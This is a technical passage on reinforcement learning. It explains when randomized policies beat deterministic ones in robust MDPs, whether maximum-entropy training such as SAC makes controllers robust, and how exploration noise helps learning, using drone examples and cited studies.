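| Fix p anywhere from 0 to 1 in advance | 0 | 2.37 | At least 2.12 | 2.37 |
| Pick p again before each action | 0 | 2.37 | 0 | 2.37 |
| Pick the result after seeing each action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p can be anything from 0 to 1, the adversary can set it to 1/2. Each action then leads to the good state half the time, so there is nothing to learn and every policy gets 2.37. This is consistent with the theorem that a known MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, because the actions tie at p = 1/2 and always taking the first is also optimal. But that policy guarantees nothing, since the adversary would then switch to p = 0. A deterministic controller can still get most of the benefit of randomizing by alternating between the actions. At worst it starts with the wrong action and takes the right one at every second visit,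 so it guarantees 2.12.

Alternating fails if the adversary can pick p again at every visit. Memory can't replace randomness in this case, because an adversary who knows a deterministic policy can predict its next action, however much memory the policy uses, and make that action the wrong one. Grand-Clément shows that tossing a coin at every visit is then optimal. Learning doesn't help, because past results can't be used to predict the next p.

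### Rectangular sets

Most work on robust MDPs assumes that the set 𝒫 is *rectangular*, meaning that the adversary can choose some parts of P independently of others. The name comes from the rectangle, which contains every point whose two coordinates each lie in a given range. This assumption has two common versions.

In an *sa-rectangular* set, the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. It can make every action as bad as possible at the same time, so each action has its own worst-case value. Mixing actions guarantees only the weighted average of these values. Some deterministic memoryless policy therefore does as well as any other policy, as in a known MDP.

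In an *s-rectangular* set, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but each choice fixes the outcomes of all the actions in that state. Suppose an east wind makes the left passage worth 2 to the drone and the right passage worth 10, while a west wind does the reverse. Always taking the same passage guarantees only 2, but choosing between them with equal probability has an expected value of 6 in either wind. If the set were sa-rectangular, the adversary could make both passages worth 2 at once, so mixing would also guarantee only 2.

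Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem introduced s-rectangular sets in 2013. Abate, Badings and colleagues note in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) that this work includes an example in which deterministic policies fall short. If an s-rectangular set is also convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, the best policy needs no memory. The set with p fixed at 0 or 1 isn't convex, which is why learning improved the guarantee there.

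Grand-Clément also describes the two kinds of set as two kinds of game. An sa-rectangular problem is like chess, where the players take turns and see each other's moves. An s-rectangular problem is like rock paper scissors, where they move at the same time.

Designers partly choose the kind of set. If they give the estimate for each action its own margin of error, the set is sa-rectangular and they can use a deterministic policy. If they limit the total error across a state's actions, the set is s-rectangular and they may need a stochastic policy. The same flight data could lead to either set. Separate margins are simpler to work with, but they can allow combinations that never occur, such as a wind that blocks both passages.

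Even when several actions depend on the same unknown, randomness helps only if making one action worse forces the adversary to make another better. If stronger turbulence lowers the value of every action, the adversary will pick the strongest turbulence allowed, and the controller can take whichever action does best in it. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) discusses a class of sets with this property, in which every transition probability is a known mixture of a few unknown factors. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the same version of each factor is worst for every action, and a deterministic policy is enough.

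### How much to randomise

A controller with many actions may need to mix only a few of them. Grand-Clément proves that for convex s-rectangular sets, the controller never needs to mix more actions in a state than the number of independent unknowns in that state plus one. If a drone's only unknown is the strength of a crosswind, and the transition probabilities change in proportion to it, the drone needs to mix at most two actions, even if it has dozens.

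The best probabilities depend on how much each action is worth. In another of his examples, one action is worth 1 if it works and the other is worth 2, and conditions that favour one hurt the other. After a failure, the controller stays where it is and tries again, with a discount factor of 0.5. Always taking the same action guarantees nothing, because the adversary can prevent it from ever working. Choosing by a fair coin flip guarantees 0.67. The best policy takes the *less* valuable action with probability √3 − 1 (about 73 per cent) and guarantees 0.85. If it took the more valuable action more often, the adversary would gain by blocking that action.

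These proportions don't indicate how likely each action is to work, since the designer has assigned no probabilities to success. They also differ from those of a maximum-entropy policy, which would favour the more valuable action if both seemed equally likely to work.

### Improving on an existing policy

A hospital or company that already has a working policy may want a guarantee that a new one will do better. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over such a baseline:

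max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of ( R(π, P) − R(baseline, P) ) ].

It matters that both returns use the same P. A common alternative compares the new policy's return under its worst conditions with the baseline's return under its best conditions. That test is so strict that the baseline can fail it when compared with itself.

In the example, the controller chooses between two actions, and the unknown conditions are either good or bad for the first. The baseline also takes the first action but follows it with a poor second step, which the new policy corrects.

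| Policy | Return in good conditions | Return in bad conditions | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First action, with the second step corrected | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second action | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each deterministic policy beats the baseline in one case and equals it in the other, so the best guaranteed improvement from a deterministic policy is 0. The mixture beats the baseline by 0.5 in both cases. Petrik and colleagues conclude that the loss from requiring a deterministic policy is unbounded, in the sense that no constant multiple of the best deterministic guarantee reaches the stochastic one.

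The size of that loss depends on requiring a strict improvement over the baseline in every case. The second action always returns 2, so it never does worse than the baseline. Its worst case is also better than that of the mixture, which can return as little as 1.5 on average. A designer who wants the highest guaranteed return would choose the second action every time. The mixture is best only for a designer who must show a gain over the baseline under all conditions.

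The uncertainty set in this problem is sa-rectangular, so a deterministic policy would be sufficient if the goal were the return itself, but it isn't once the baseline's return is subtracted. Conditions that hurt the first action also lower the baseline's return, which improves the second action's return relative to the baseline. The adversary therefore can't make both actions do badly against the baseline at the same time.

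Finding the best policy for this goal is NP-hard, so Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the baseline's transition probabilities as exactly known. This is often reasonable because an organisation has usually collected most of its data while using the baseline. Under this approximation, the baseline's return is a constant, so the problem becomes an ordinary sa-rectangular one and a deterministic policy is again enough.

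### Reasons to insist on a deterministic policy

Some designers would give up part of a guarantee to avoid random decisions. Grand-Clément gives the example of a policy that assigns treatments to patients according to their health. If the policy were random, a doctor would have to explain to two patients in the same condition why a random number generator had given them different treatments. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, add that there is no legal framework for assigning liability in such cases. They also mention that pedestrians and other drivers need to predict how self-driving cars will move, and that safety certification requires behaviour that testers can reproduce. In some problems, an action is a choice such as a factory layout, which can't be changed at random each day.

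Mannor, Mebel and Xu introduced a model called "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", which limits the number of places where conditions can differ from the designer's estimates. This avoids the pessimism of rectangular sets, which allow things to go wrong everywhere at once. The limit can also make randomness valuable. In a small example, choosing between two actions with equal probability guarantees 1/2, while any deterministic policy guarantees 0.

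Requiring the policy to be deterministic also makes the best one harder to compute. When only the rewards are uncertain, an efficient method can find the best stochastic policy, because its probabilities can vary continuously. Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with two decisions in a row and one reward that may fall short. For that case, they give an efficient algorithm that guarantees nearly a fifth of the best deterministic result. For longer problems, they show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best deterministic result unless P = NP.

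A deterministic policy can sometimes use the environment's randomness in place of its own. Suppose gusts push a drone to the left or right of its path with equal probability, and the adversary has to close one of two landing sites before the flight. If the drone goes to the site on the side it was pushed to, it reaches an open site half the time, just as it would by tossing a coin. Feinberg and Piunovskiy's result about replacing a coin flip with fine details of the state relies on a similar idea. This substitution doesn't work if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, because the adversary can then close a different site for each position of the drone.

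### The adversary must not see the draw

In all of these examples, the adversary may know the policy's probabilities but not which action the controller will draw. Abate and colleagues call this the standard assumption for robust MDPs, and the gain from randomness depends on it. A pursuing drone that knows its target turns left half the time can't plan for the turn in advance. But the randomness gains the target little or nothing if the drone can see the turn begin and react quickly enough, or if it can predict the output of the target's random number generator.

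Wind does not adapt to a drone's policy, and Abate and colleagues use a drone in uncertain wind as an example of a problem where planning only for the worst case may be too cautious. Good and bad policies can also have the same worst case. In one of their examples, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another reaches it with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.5. If ξ = 0, neither action ever reaches that state, so every policy, including a coin toss, has the same guarantee of zero. At any other value, always taking the second action is best. Their method picks that policy because, among the policies with the best guarantee, it looks for one that no other policy can beat at some value of ξ without doing worse at another.

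## Does training for high entropy make a controller robust?

Training for high entropy can protect a controller against some changes in its environment, mostly small or scattered ones. It doesn't guarantee robustness in general, and it can ruin performance in tasks that need precise commands. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual argument for high-entropy training. When several actions look about equally good, the entropy bonus keeps some probability on all of them, whereas a deterministic policy "can become brittle when the state estimate is noisy".

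Eysenbach and Levine (2021) make the main theoretical case in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. They prove that a policy trained for reward plus entropy has a guarantee against an adversary, as in a robust MDP, and test such policies on simulated robots.

### When an adversary changes the rewards

In their simplest example, action A pays 2 and action B pays 1. An adversary who knows the policy's probabilities may change these rewards. If the adversary lowers A's reward by x and B's by y, where a negative number means a rise, the changes must satisfy

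eˣ + eʸ ≤ e^ε,

where ε is the adversary's budget. With a budget of 1, the adversary can lower A's reward by 0.54 without touching B's. To lower A's reward by 0.9, the adversary has to raise B's by at least 1.35.

| Policy | Average with the original rewards | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 1 |
| A 73 per cent of the time, B 27 per cent | 1.73 | 1.31 |
| A and B equally often | 1.5 | 1.19 |

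The policy in the middle row is the maximum-entropy policy at a temperature of 1. It has the best guarantee because, for every policy in this example, the guaranteed average is

E[r] + H(π) − ε.

The budget is the same for all policies, so the policy with the most reward plus entropy also has the highest guarantee. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem extends this to tasks with many states, where the adversary can use more of the budget in some states than in others.

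Mixing helps here for the same reason it helped the drone with two passages. The adversary can make one action much worse only by making the other better. If the adversary could instead lower each reward independently by up to 1, always taking A would guarantee 1, and the maximum-entropy policy would guarantee only 0.73.

The temperature determines which of these adversaries the policy guards against. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, work out the two extremes. At temperatures near zero, the adversary can lower every reward by up to the budget, and a deterministic policy is good enough. At very high temperatures, the budget limits only the average cut, so the adversary can take the whole amount from one place. On this definition, a higher temperature guards against more reward functions. Eysenbach and Levine find the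 opposite, because their budget doesn't grow with the temperature. So even for changes in reward, whether more entropy makes a policy more robust depends on how one measures the adversary's power.

### When an adversary changes the dynamics

A drone's designer usually worries less about a changed reward than about changed dynamics, such as a heavier payload or stronger wind. Eysenbach and Levine have a second theorem for this case, but it applies only if the controller trains on a different reward from the one the designer cares about. If r is the original reward, which must be positive, and a run has T steps, the training reward is

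r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(next state),

where H(next state) is the entropy of the next state given the current state and action. Training for r̄ plus policy entropy then maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return:

worst-case return ≥ T × exp(expected sum of r̄ and policy entropy).

The proof turns a change in dynamics into a change in reward:

1. Write the return under the changed dynamics as an average over runs under the original dynamics. Each run's weight is the ratio of its new probability to its old one.
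2. Take logarithms. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the weights become terms added to the log rewards.
3. Treat those added terms as an adversary's changes to the reward, and apply the earlier theorem. The worst changes within the budget leave the log rewards plus the entropy of the action and the next state.

The logarithm makes the training reward pessimistic. A run that earns 100 on half of its steps and 1 on the others averages 50.5, but its average log reward equals that of a run that earns 10 on every step. The next-state entropy term rewards the drone for flying where its motion is hard to predict, which should also make the drone harder for an adversary to exploit. If gusts are equally strong everywhere, this term is constant and the designer can ignore it. Otherwise, computing it requires a model of the gusts.

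For discrete actions and states, the adversary's budget in this theorem is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so the guarantee covers a larger set of changed dynamics when the policy has more entropy. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the policy is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on, and that the entropy coefficient must be fairly large to give useful protection.

The set of changes also differs from the sets that control engineers commonly use, and Eysenbach and Levine warn that the policy may not be robust over those. If the gusts are Gaussian and the drone's position has no bounds, the theorem's measure of change is infinite unless the new wind is gustier than the old one. The set therefore excludes a steady extra breeze with the same gusts, but may include that breeze if the gusts are also stronger.

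A better proof could not turn this lower bound into an exact match. Ashlag and colleagues show why with a task in which every state gives the same reward. The return is then the same under any dynamics, so the correct allowance for uncertain dynamics is zero for every policy. An entropy bonus doesn't depend on the reward, so it isn't zero in this task. They prove that no reward-independent bonus, whether for varied actions or varied states, can exactly solve a robust problem with uncertain dynamics.

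They also prove that an entropy bonus can greatly increase the loss from bad luck in a known environment. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 10, while another gives 20 with probability 0.99 and −981 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 9.99, almost the same as the certain reward. At a temperature of 1, a maximum-entropy policy takes the gamble about half the time, so about one run in 200 ends at −981. However large the loss, the policy would stay the same if the gamble's usual reward were raised to keep its average at 9.99.

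### Obstacles, heavier robots and shifted holes

The experiments by Eysenbach and Levine are more encouraging than these limits suggest. In one, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal on an empty table. Eysenbach and Levine then placed a barrier of three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, between the puck and the goal, and ran each policy for 100 episodes. The policy trained with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 used many routes and often got around the barrier, while a policy trained with almost no entropy bonus used a single route and nearly always hit it. The main text calls this baseline TD3, but the appendix describes it as the same SAC program with a coefficient of 0.00001. If the appendix is right, the entropy bonus explains the difference.

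In a variant of this task, the puck was knocked in a random direction after 20 steps. Policies trained with different entropy coefficients all did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest coefficient coped with bigger knocks.

Another task was to insert a peg into a hole. After training, a search algorithm looked for the shift in the hole's position that would lower each policy's performance the most. When the shift was small, both the entropy-trained policy and the standard one succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the entropy-trained policy succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

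Eysenbach and Levine also changed the masses of three simulated walking robots. They compared SAC with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two methods that train a controller against an opponent that disturbs it. They averaged each result over 30 episodes and repeated it with five random seeds. SAC with a large entropy coefficient did about as well as both methods or better. PR-MDP and NR-MDP used an older algorithm, DDPG, so SAC's success might have come from its better design. To check, they gave the two methods larger networks, a second critic or more exploration noise. None of these changes helped much overall, though with larger networks PR-MDP became the best method for the heaviest versions of one robot, Hopper.

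Some of these tasks, as described, use ordinary rewards rather than the theorem's pessimistic reward, so the experiments test whether entropy training works in practice, not whether the bound holds. A further test on four standard control tasks used the worst-case reward from the reward theorem, r − log π(a|s), and only the entropy-trained policies scored well. But the average of that quantity is reward plus entropy, which SAC trains for, so this result adds little independent evidence.

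When the policies succeeded by using many routes, random actions helped them just as they help a memoryless drone with two possible exits. In both cases, a controller with memory could succeed without random actions.

### Why added noise did not work as well

A simpler way to get varied behaviour is to train an ordinary deterministic policy and add noise to its commands. Eysenbach and Levine tried this in a 2D navigation task. The controller started near the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right, passing penalised regions early on. After training, they added an L-shaped obstacle to the second half of the route.

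The deterministic policy always hit the new obstacle. With enough Gaussian noise it could get around the obstacle, but the noise also sent it into the penalized regions at the start. The entropy-trained policy varied its actions very little near those regions and much more afterwards, and it often avoided the obstacle without incurring the earlier penalty.

This follows from the formula σ² = α/(2k), which makes the policy narrower in states where a stray command does more harm. A Gaussian policy with the same σ in every state can't adjust this way, so its designer has to choose between too much noise in some states and too little in others.

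### Separating entropy from the algorithm

Comparisons between SAC and TD3, or between SAC and PPO, change several things at once. Ashlag and colleagues instead kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the entropy bonus. They trained controllers with no bonus, with a bonus for the entropy of their actions, and with an additional bonus for *state entropy*, which is higher when a controller visits a wider range of states. For each kind of bonus, they used the largest coefficient that lowered performance in the original environment by less than 5 per cent. They trained with 25 random seeds and tested each policy for 200 episodes.

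On a grid that was empty during training, the results depended on what changed:

| Change at test time | Bonus for action entropy | With state entropy added |
|---|---|---|
| Small obstacles scattered evenly | Much better than no bonus | About as good, or slightly worse |
| A large wall across part of the grid | Far less help | Clearly the best |
| Goal moved to a random place | Better than no bonus | Better still |

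A bonus for action entropy tends to spread a controller's movements around one main route, which helps it get past a small obstacle but not a wall that blocks the whole route. A bonus for state entropy encourages several distinct routes. The same pattern appeared in a puck-pushing task like Eysenbach and Levine's, with a wall placed in front of the goal.

State entropy is harder to train for than action entropy because the algorithm has to estimate it from many complete runs. When each estimate used too few runs, training for state entropy protected the controller less well than training for action entropy. With only one run per estimate, the controller maximises the estimate by taking the longest possible route every time, which is deterministic behaviour.

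Entropy training can also help a controller that doesn't act randomly once trained. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, trained SAC at several temperatures and then ran only each policy's most likely action. They explain the benefit with a grid that has a cliff along one edge. Away from the cliff, all four moves are safe, so a safe policy's entropy can reach log 4, or 1.39. Next to the cliff, only three moves are safe, so the limit is log 3, or 1.10. An entropy bonus therefore rewards the controller for staying away from the cliff, and a higher temperature leads to a longer but safer route.

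They then tested a pendulum that starts upright. The reward encouraged it to lean 40 degrees, further than its motor could hold, and falling past 90 degrees counted as failure. Training had no disturbances, but the tests added random noise to the commands, with 100 episodes for each temperature. Controllers trained at higher temperatures balanced closer to upright and withstood stronger noise, but earned less reward. With Hopper, a one-legged robot, higher temperatures also made the controller safer but slower. Some of these controllers stood still, which earned the reward for staying healthy and avoided almost all risk.

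These deterministic controllers were safer because of the behaviour they had learned. This fits Mahran and colleagues' finding that their SAC drone recovered from distant starting points while running deterministically. If robustness matters, Massiani and colleagues advise against the common practice of lowering the temperature towards the end of training. They also find that the penalty for failure has to grow with the temperature, because a large enough entropy bonus will outweigh any fixed penalty.

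Entropy training may also help with noisy sensors. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested controllers of chaotic systems with Gaussian noise in their observations and found a link between entropy training and robustness to that noise. This supports the textbook's claim about noisy state estimates more directly, but the result is also about training and doesn't show that a controller should keep acting at random afterwards.

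Some of SAC's ordinary performance may not depend on the entropy bonus. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) turned the bonus off in algorithms for Atari games. The standard discrete version of SAC did badly without it, but redesigned versions kept their scores. Taking ten policy updates at a time instead of one also kept the redesigned policies' entropy high without the bonus.

### How an entropy bonus can pick the wrong state

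The cliff example works because having many options there is a sign of safety, but it can also mean that nothing the controller does will help. Zhang and colleagues build a small problem around this possibility. It uses the good state described earlier, where the reward is 1 for commands within 0.1 of zero and −20 for others, and the bad state, where the reward is −1 for every command from −1 to 1. They add a starting choice in which a negative command leads to the good state and any other command leads to the bad one.

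Anyone judging by reward alone would choose the good state, which can pay 2 more. With an entropy bonus at α = 1, the comparison changes. Spreading commands evenly over a range of width w has entropy log w. The safe band in the good state has a width of 0.2, and the full range in the bad state has a width of 2, so the values including entropy are

good state: 1 + log 0.2 ≈ −0.61

bad state: −1 + log 2 ≈ −0.31

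After discounting by 0.99, these become −0.603 and −0.304, and the bad state wins.

The exact maximum-entropy policy would choose the bad state about 57 per cent of the time. SAC ended there in almost every run, because its Gaussian policy has only one peak, which settled in the middle of the commands that lead to the bad state. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

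The mistake depends on the temperature and the rewards. The good state has the higher value if the temperature is below about 0.87, or if α = 1 and the reward for the bad state is below about −1.3. This agrees with the finding that penalties for failure must increase with the temperature. But lowering the temperature doesn't rule out this kind of mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that at any temperature above zero, some reward for the bad state will mislead the policy. At α = 0.2, for example, any reward between 0.54 and 1 would mislead it.

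The cost of this mistake grows with the precision that the task requires. If good performance needs commands within a band of width w, and a worse option allows the full range of width 2, the entropy bonus favours the worse option by

α log(2/w).

For a band of 0.2, this is 2.3α per step, and for a band of 0.002 it is 6.9α per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a difference that lasted indefinitely would count about 100 times as much. A drone that has to fly precisely for several seconds can therefore lose a large bonus, compared with one that is already falling and can't recover.

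### A trap that fits any task

Zhang and colleagues turn this example into a general theorem. They start with any MDP that has a continuous range of actions, and any state s in it. They then insert a new state between s and each state that could follow it. Each new state has two ranges of actions. One range continues to the original next state, and the other leads to a dead end.

The designer of the trap can give each inserted state any value under the entropy objective by choosing the widths of the two ranges and the reward at the dead end. Since a maximum-entropy policy chooses actions according to those values, the designer can make it follow any distribution of actions at s, including the worst one. A policy trained for reward alone takes the commands that continue, and a small reward makes up for the extra step, so its best behaviour doesn't change.

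Adding such states throughout the MDP can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task, without changing the best possible return. More training or better exploration wouldn't help, because this policy is optimal under the entropy objective. The theorem shows how bad the policy can get, but not how often ordinary tasks contain such states.

### Where SAC loses and where it wins

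Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with PPO in six simulated environments with more realistic tasks, using five random seeds. SAC had an entropy coefficient of 0.2, and PPO had none. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a path and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at swinging up a two-link arm, getting around a wall and making Hopper move forward.

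On the quadrotor, SAC's success depended on how much precision the task required. SAC learned to fly well in a simplified version where the controller set only total thrust and pitch. When the controller had to set the speeds of all four rotors, SAC always failed, while PPO could still learn the task.

To test whether entropy was the cause, Zhang and colleagues trained an extra critic on SAC's own data, but without entropy in its value estimates. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, the extra critic gave high values only to a small range of commands that braked and steered back, and PPO also braked and steered back. SAC's usual critic gave high values to a broad range of commands, and SAC steered further off the track. On the quadrotor, SAC similarly failed to give enough thrust to stay up. In both cases, SAC had collected enough data to find a better command, but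 the entropy in its value estimates kept it from doing so.

The same distortion helped SAC on other tasks. In front of the wall, PPO settled on moving straight ahead because that brought a quick reward, and its σ shrank before it found a way around. SAC's entropy bonus kept it trying other directions. In Hopper, the bonus made the robot lean forward when the current reward estimates favoured a more stable pose, and this risky move eventually led to a better gait. The bonus helped learning in both tasks, but neither result is evidence that the finished controllers can withstand changes in their environment.

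Zhang and colleagues also tested a fix, called SAC-AdaEnt. It trains critics with and without entropy and compares their values for a sample of actions in each state. Where the two disagree strongly, the policy learns from the critic without entropy, and elsewhere it learns from the usual one. They tried the same change on soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm. Higher scores are better:

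| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed temperature | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 | −6,083 | 2,998 |
| Soft Q-learning with the same fix | −2,078 | −4,499 | 3,116 |

The vehicle scores for SAC varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 640 to 870, so the improvement is uncertain. The quadrotor result is clearer, because the fix roughly halved the loss and cut the standard deviation from 245 to 45. Automatic tuning helped the vehicle but not the quadrotor, probably because it sets one temperature for all states. A drone may need precise commands in one state and tolerate much less precise ones in the next. Zhang and colleagues don't offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two critics reliably becomes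 unrealistic when there are many action dimensions.

These scores come from the environments in which the controllers trained, whereas Eysenbach and Levine changed the environment before testing theirs. A controller can therefore lose precision on its original task and still cope better with a moved obstacle. Which effect matters more depends on how much error the task allows. A drone has room to vary its path when crossing an open field but not when flying through a narrow gap.

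*Mind Your Entropy* (2025) controls entropy more directly by constraining its total over a run instead of tuning it one step at a time. On standard continuous-control tasks, this gave higher final returns and more stable training than strong maximum-entropy algorithms.

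## How does randomness help a controller learn?

Random actions are most useful during training, even for a controller that will fly deterministically afterward. A controller that always takes the same action in a given state produces no data on what other actions would have done there. Varying its actions lets the training algorithm work out how to improve the policy and smooths sudden jumps in the return. It can also lead the controller to new rewards.

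### Learning from sampled actions

Take the earlier choice between action A, worth 5 on average, and action B, worth 4. Suppose a policy gives each action an adjustable score θ(a) and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(θ(a)). Its expected reward is J = Σ π(a)r(a). Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π,

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a) = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[r(a) ∇log π(a)].

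The last expression is an average over actions that the policy picks. An algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient by trying actions and recording their rewards, without knowing the rewards for the actions it did not try.

The same step works for a whole flight. The probability of a flight is a product of the policy's terms and the environment's terms, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on θ and drop out of the gradient. The result is the policy gradient theorem:

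∇J = E[ Σ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The algorithm doesn't need a model of the gusts, and it can use the return observed after each action in place of Q. Subtracting from that return a number that depends only on the state leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged and can make the estimates less noisy, which is why PPO uses the advantage.

For a policy with one score per action, the derivative for action a is π(a)(r(a) − J). If the controller picks A and B equally often, J is 4.5, and the derivatives are 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. If it picks A 1 per cent of the time, the derivative for A falls to about 0.01. If it never picks A, the derivative is zero, and the controller never learns that A is better.

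Sampling can also harm learning when an algorithm's updates respond too strongly to the sampled actions. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues) compares the plain method with a faster one, the natural policy gradient. With exact gradients, the plain method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, while the natural policy gradient's shrinks exponentially. With sampled actions, the natural policy gradient raises the score of the action just tried by ηr(a)/π(a), where η is the step size, and leaves the other scores unchanged.

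Suppose two actions always give rewards of 1 and 0.9, η is 1, and the policy starts by picking them equally often. If it tries the worse action first, that action's probability jumps to 86 per cent. A second try raises it to 95 per cent. About 39 per cent of runs never try the better action. These rewards have no noise, so the failure comes entirely from the policy's own random choices. Mei and colleagues prove that if an algorithm has no outside information about which actions are better and is certain to reach the best policy, its shortfall can't shrink faster than 1/t. A faster algorithm without that information has some chance of settling on the wrong policy.

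### Following the slope of a critic

A deterministic policy has no log π to differentiate. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, use the chain rule instead:

∇J = E[ Σ γᵗ ∇μ(sₜ) × ∂Q(sₜ, a)/∂a ], with the slope of Q taken at a = μ(sₜ).

The algorithm shifts each command in the direction that increases Q, as DDPG does. In the one-dimensional example, the part of Q that depends on the command u is −(x + u)². If the drone is 1 metre from the target (x = 1) and its policy moves it halfway back, u is −0.5 and the slope of Q with respect to u is −1. A slightly lower u would therefore increase Q by moving the drone closer to the target.

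The controller sends only one command at a time, so the algorithm can't measure this slope directly in flight and has to learn a critic and differentiate it. But if the controller always sends u = −0.5x, its data fit a critic whose output doesn't depend on the command and whose slope is therefore zero. This is why DDPG and TD3 add noise to their commands during training. Cheng, Guo and Zhang (2025), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State*, prove that in their setting, trying commands close to the current one is enough to learn the gradient. Exploration therefore need not disturb control much, but an algorithm that tries only nearby commands won't find a much better one far away.

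The score-function method needs no critic, but its gradient estimates get noisier as the policy gets closer to deterministic. For a Gaussian policy, the derivative of log π with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ². If gusts add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the return, the error they add to a gradient estimate from one decision has a standard deviation of 1/σ. That standard deviation is 5 at σ = 0.2 and 50 at σ = 0.02, so the narrower policy needs 100 times as many samples for the same accuracy. A critic averages out much of this noise, but its slope may be wrong.

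Silver and colleagues showed that the stochastic policy gradient approaches the deterministic one as the policy's noise shrinks to zero, and Cheng and colleagues extended this result to continuous time. SAC's gradient is closer to DDPG's than to PPO's because SAC also follows the critic's slope, at an action drawn from its policy.

### Smoothing out the cliffs

Suppose a drone earns 1 for clearing a ledge, which takes a climb command of at least 0.3, and 0 otherwise. If its command is 0, a slightly larger one earns no more, so the slope gives no guidance. Now draw the command from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected reward becomes

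J(μ) = E[f(μ + σε)],

where f is the original reward and ε is a standard Gaussian draw. At σ = 0.2, a mean of 0 clears the ledge 7 per cent of the time, and a mean of 0.1 clears it 16 per cent of the time. The cliff has become a slope that the algorithm can climb. At σ = 0.02, the ledge is 15 standard deviations away, and the algorithm would in practice never see a success.

Averaging can also remove small peaks where training might get stuck. Take the reward

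f(a) = −a² + 0.05 cos(10πa),

a broad hill with ripples 0.2 apart. Noise with σ = 0.1 shrinks the ripples to 0.7 per cent of their height but leaves the slope of the hill unchanged, so only the central peak remains.

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) found in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* that policy optimization could be hard even with exact gradients, because of the shape of the objective. In some environments, but not all, a more random policy made the objective smoother, which connected separate peaks and allowed larger learning steps.

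Smoothing also changes the objective. A command of exactly 0.3 always clears the ledge, but a noisy command with that mean fails half the time, so training pushes the mean higher, even if climbing uses energy. Reducing σ during training lets the mean move back towards 0.3. Gusts that add to the climb smooth the objective just as policy noise does, which follows from Todorov's equivalence between noisy commands and noisy dynamics.

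### Twenty correct turns

Smoothing doesn't help if random actions almost never reach the reward. Suppose a tunnel has 20 junctions, and at each one a turn leads either onward or to a dead end that ends the flight. The only reward is at the far end. A drone that flips a fair coin at every junction gets there with probability

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

so it needs about a million flights on average. Until its first success every return is zero, and so is every score-function estimate of the gradient. An entropy bonus makes this no better, because the policy with the most entropy is the one that flips fair coins.

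A drone that remembers its dead ends does far better, because it can repeat the turns that worked and switch the one that failed. Each failed flight settles one junction, so it needs at most 21 flights, and 11 on average if both turns are equally likely to be right. This search involves no randomness, but the drone must learn from each dead end which turn was wrong. If the drone found out only at the end of the tunnel whether all its turns had been right, even a systematic search would take about 524,000 flights on average.

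### Noise that lasts

In continuous control, noise often fails to take the system far because successive random commands cancel. If each command moves a drone by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the draws are independent, then after 100 steps the drone is typically

√100 = 10

units from where it started. If it draws once and repeats the same command, it is typically 100 units away. Drawing a new command every 10 steps takes it about 32 units. The spread of the commands at any single step is the same in all three cases.

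Designers describe such patterns by colour, which depends on β when the strength of the noise at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β. White noise (β = 0) is independent from step to step, pink noise has β = 1, and red noise (β = 2) drifts slowly. In *Pink Noise Is All You Need*, Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023) tested SAC and another algorithm on a wide range of environments. Pink noise did significantly better than white noise, and also better than Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, a common choice close to red, so they recommended pink noise as the default.

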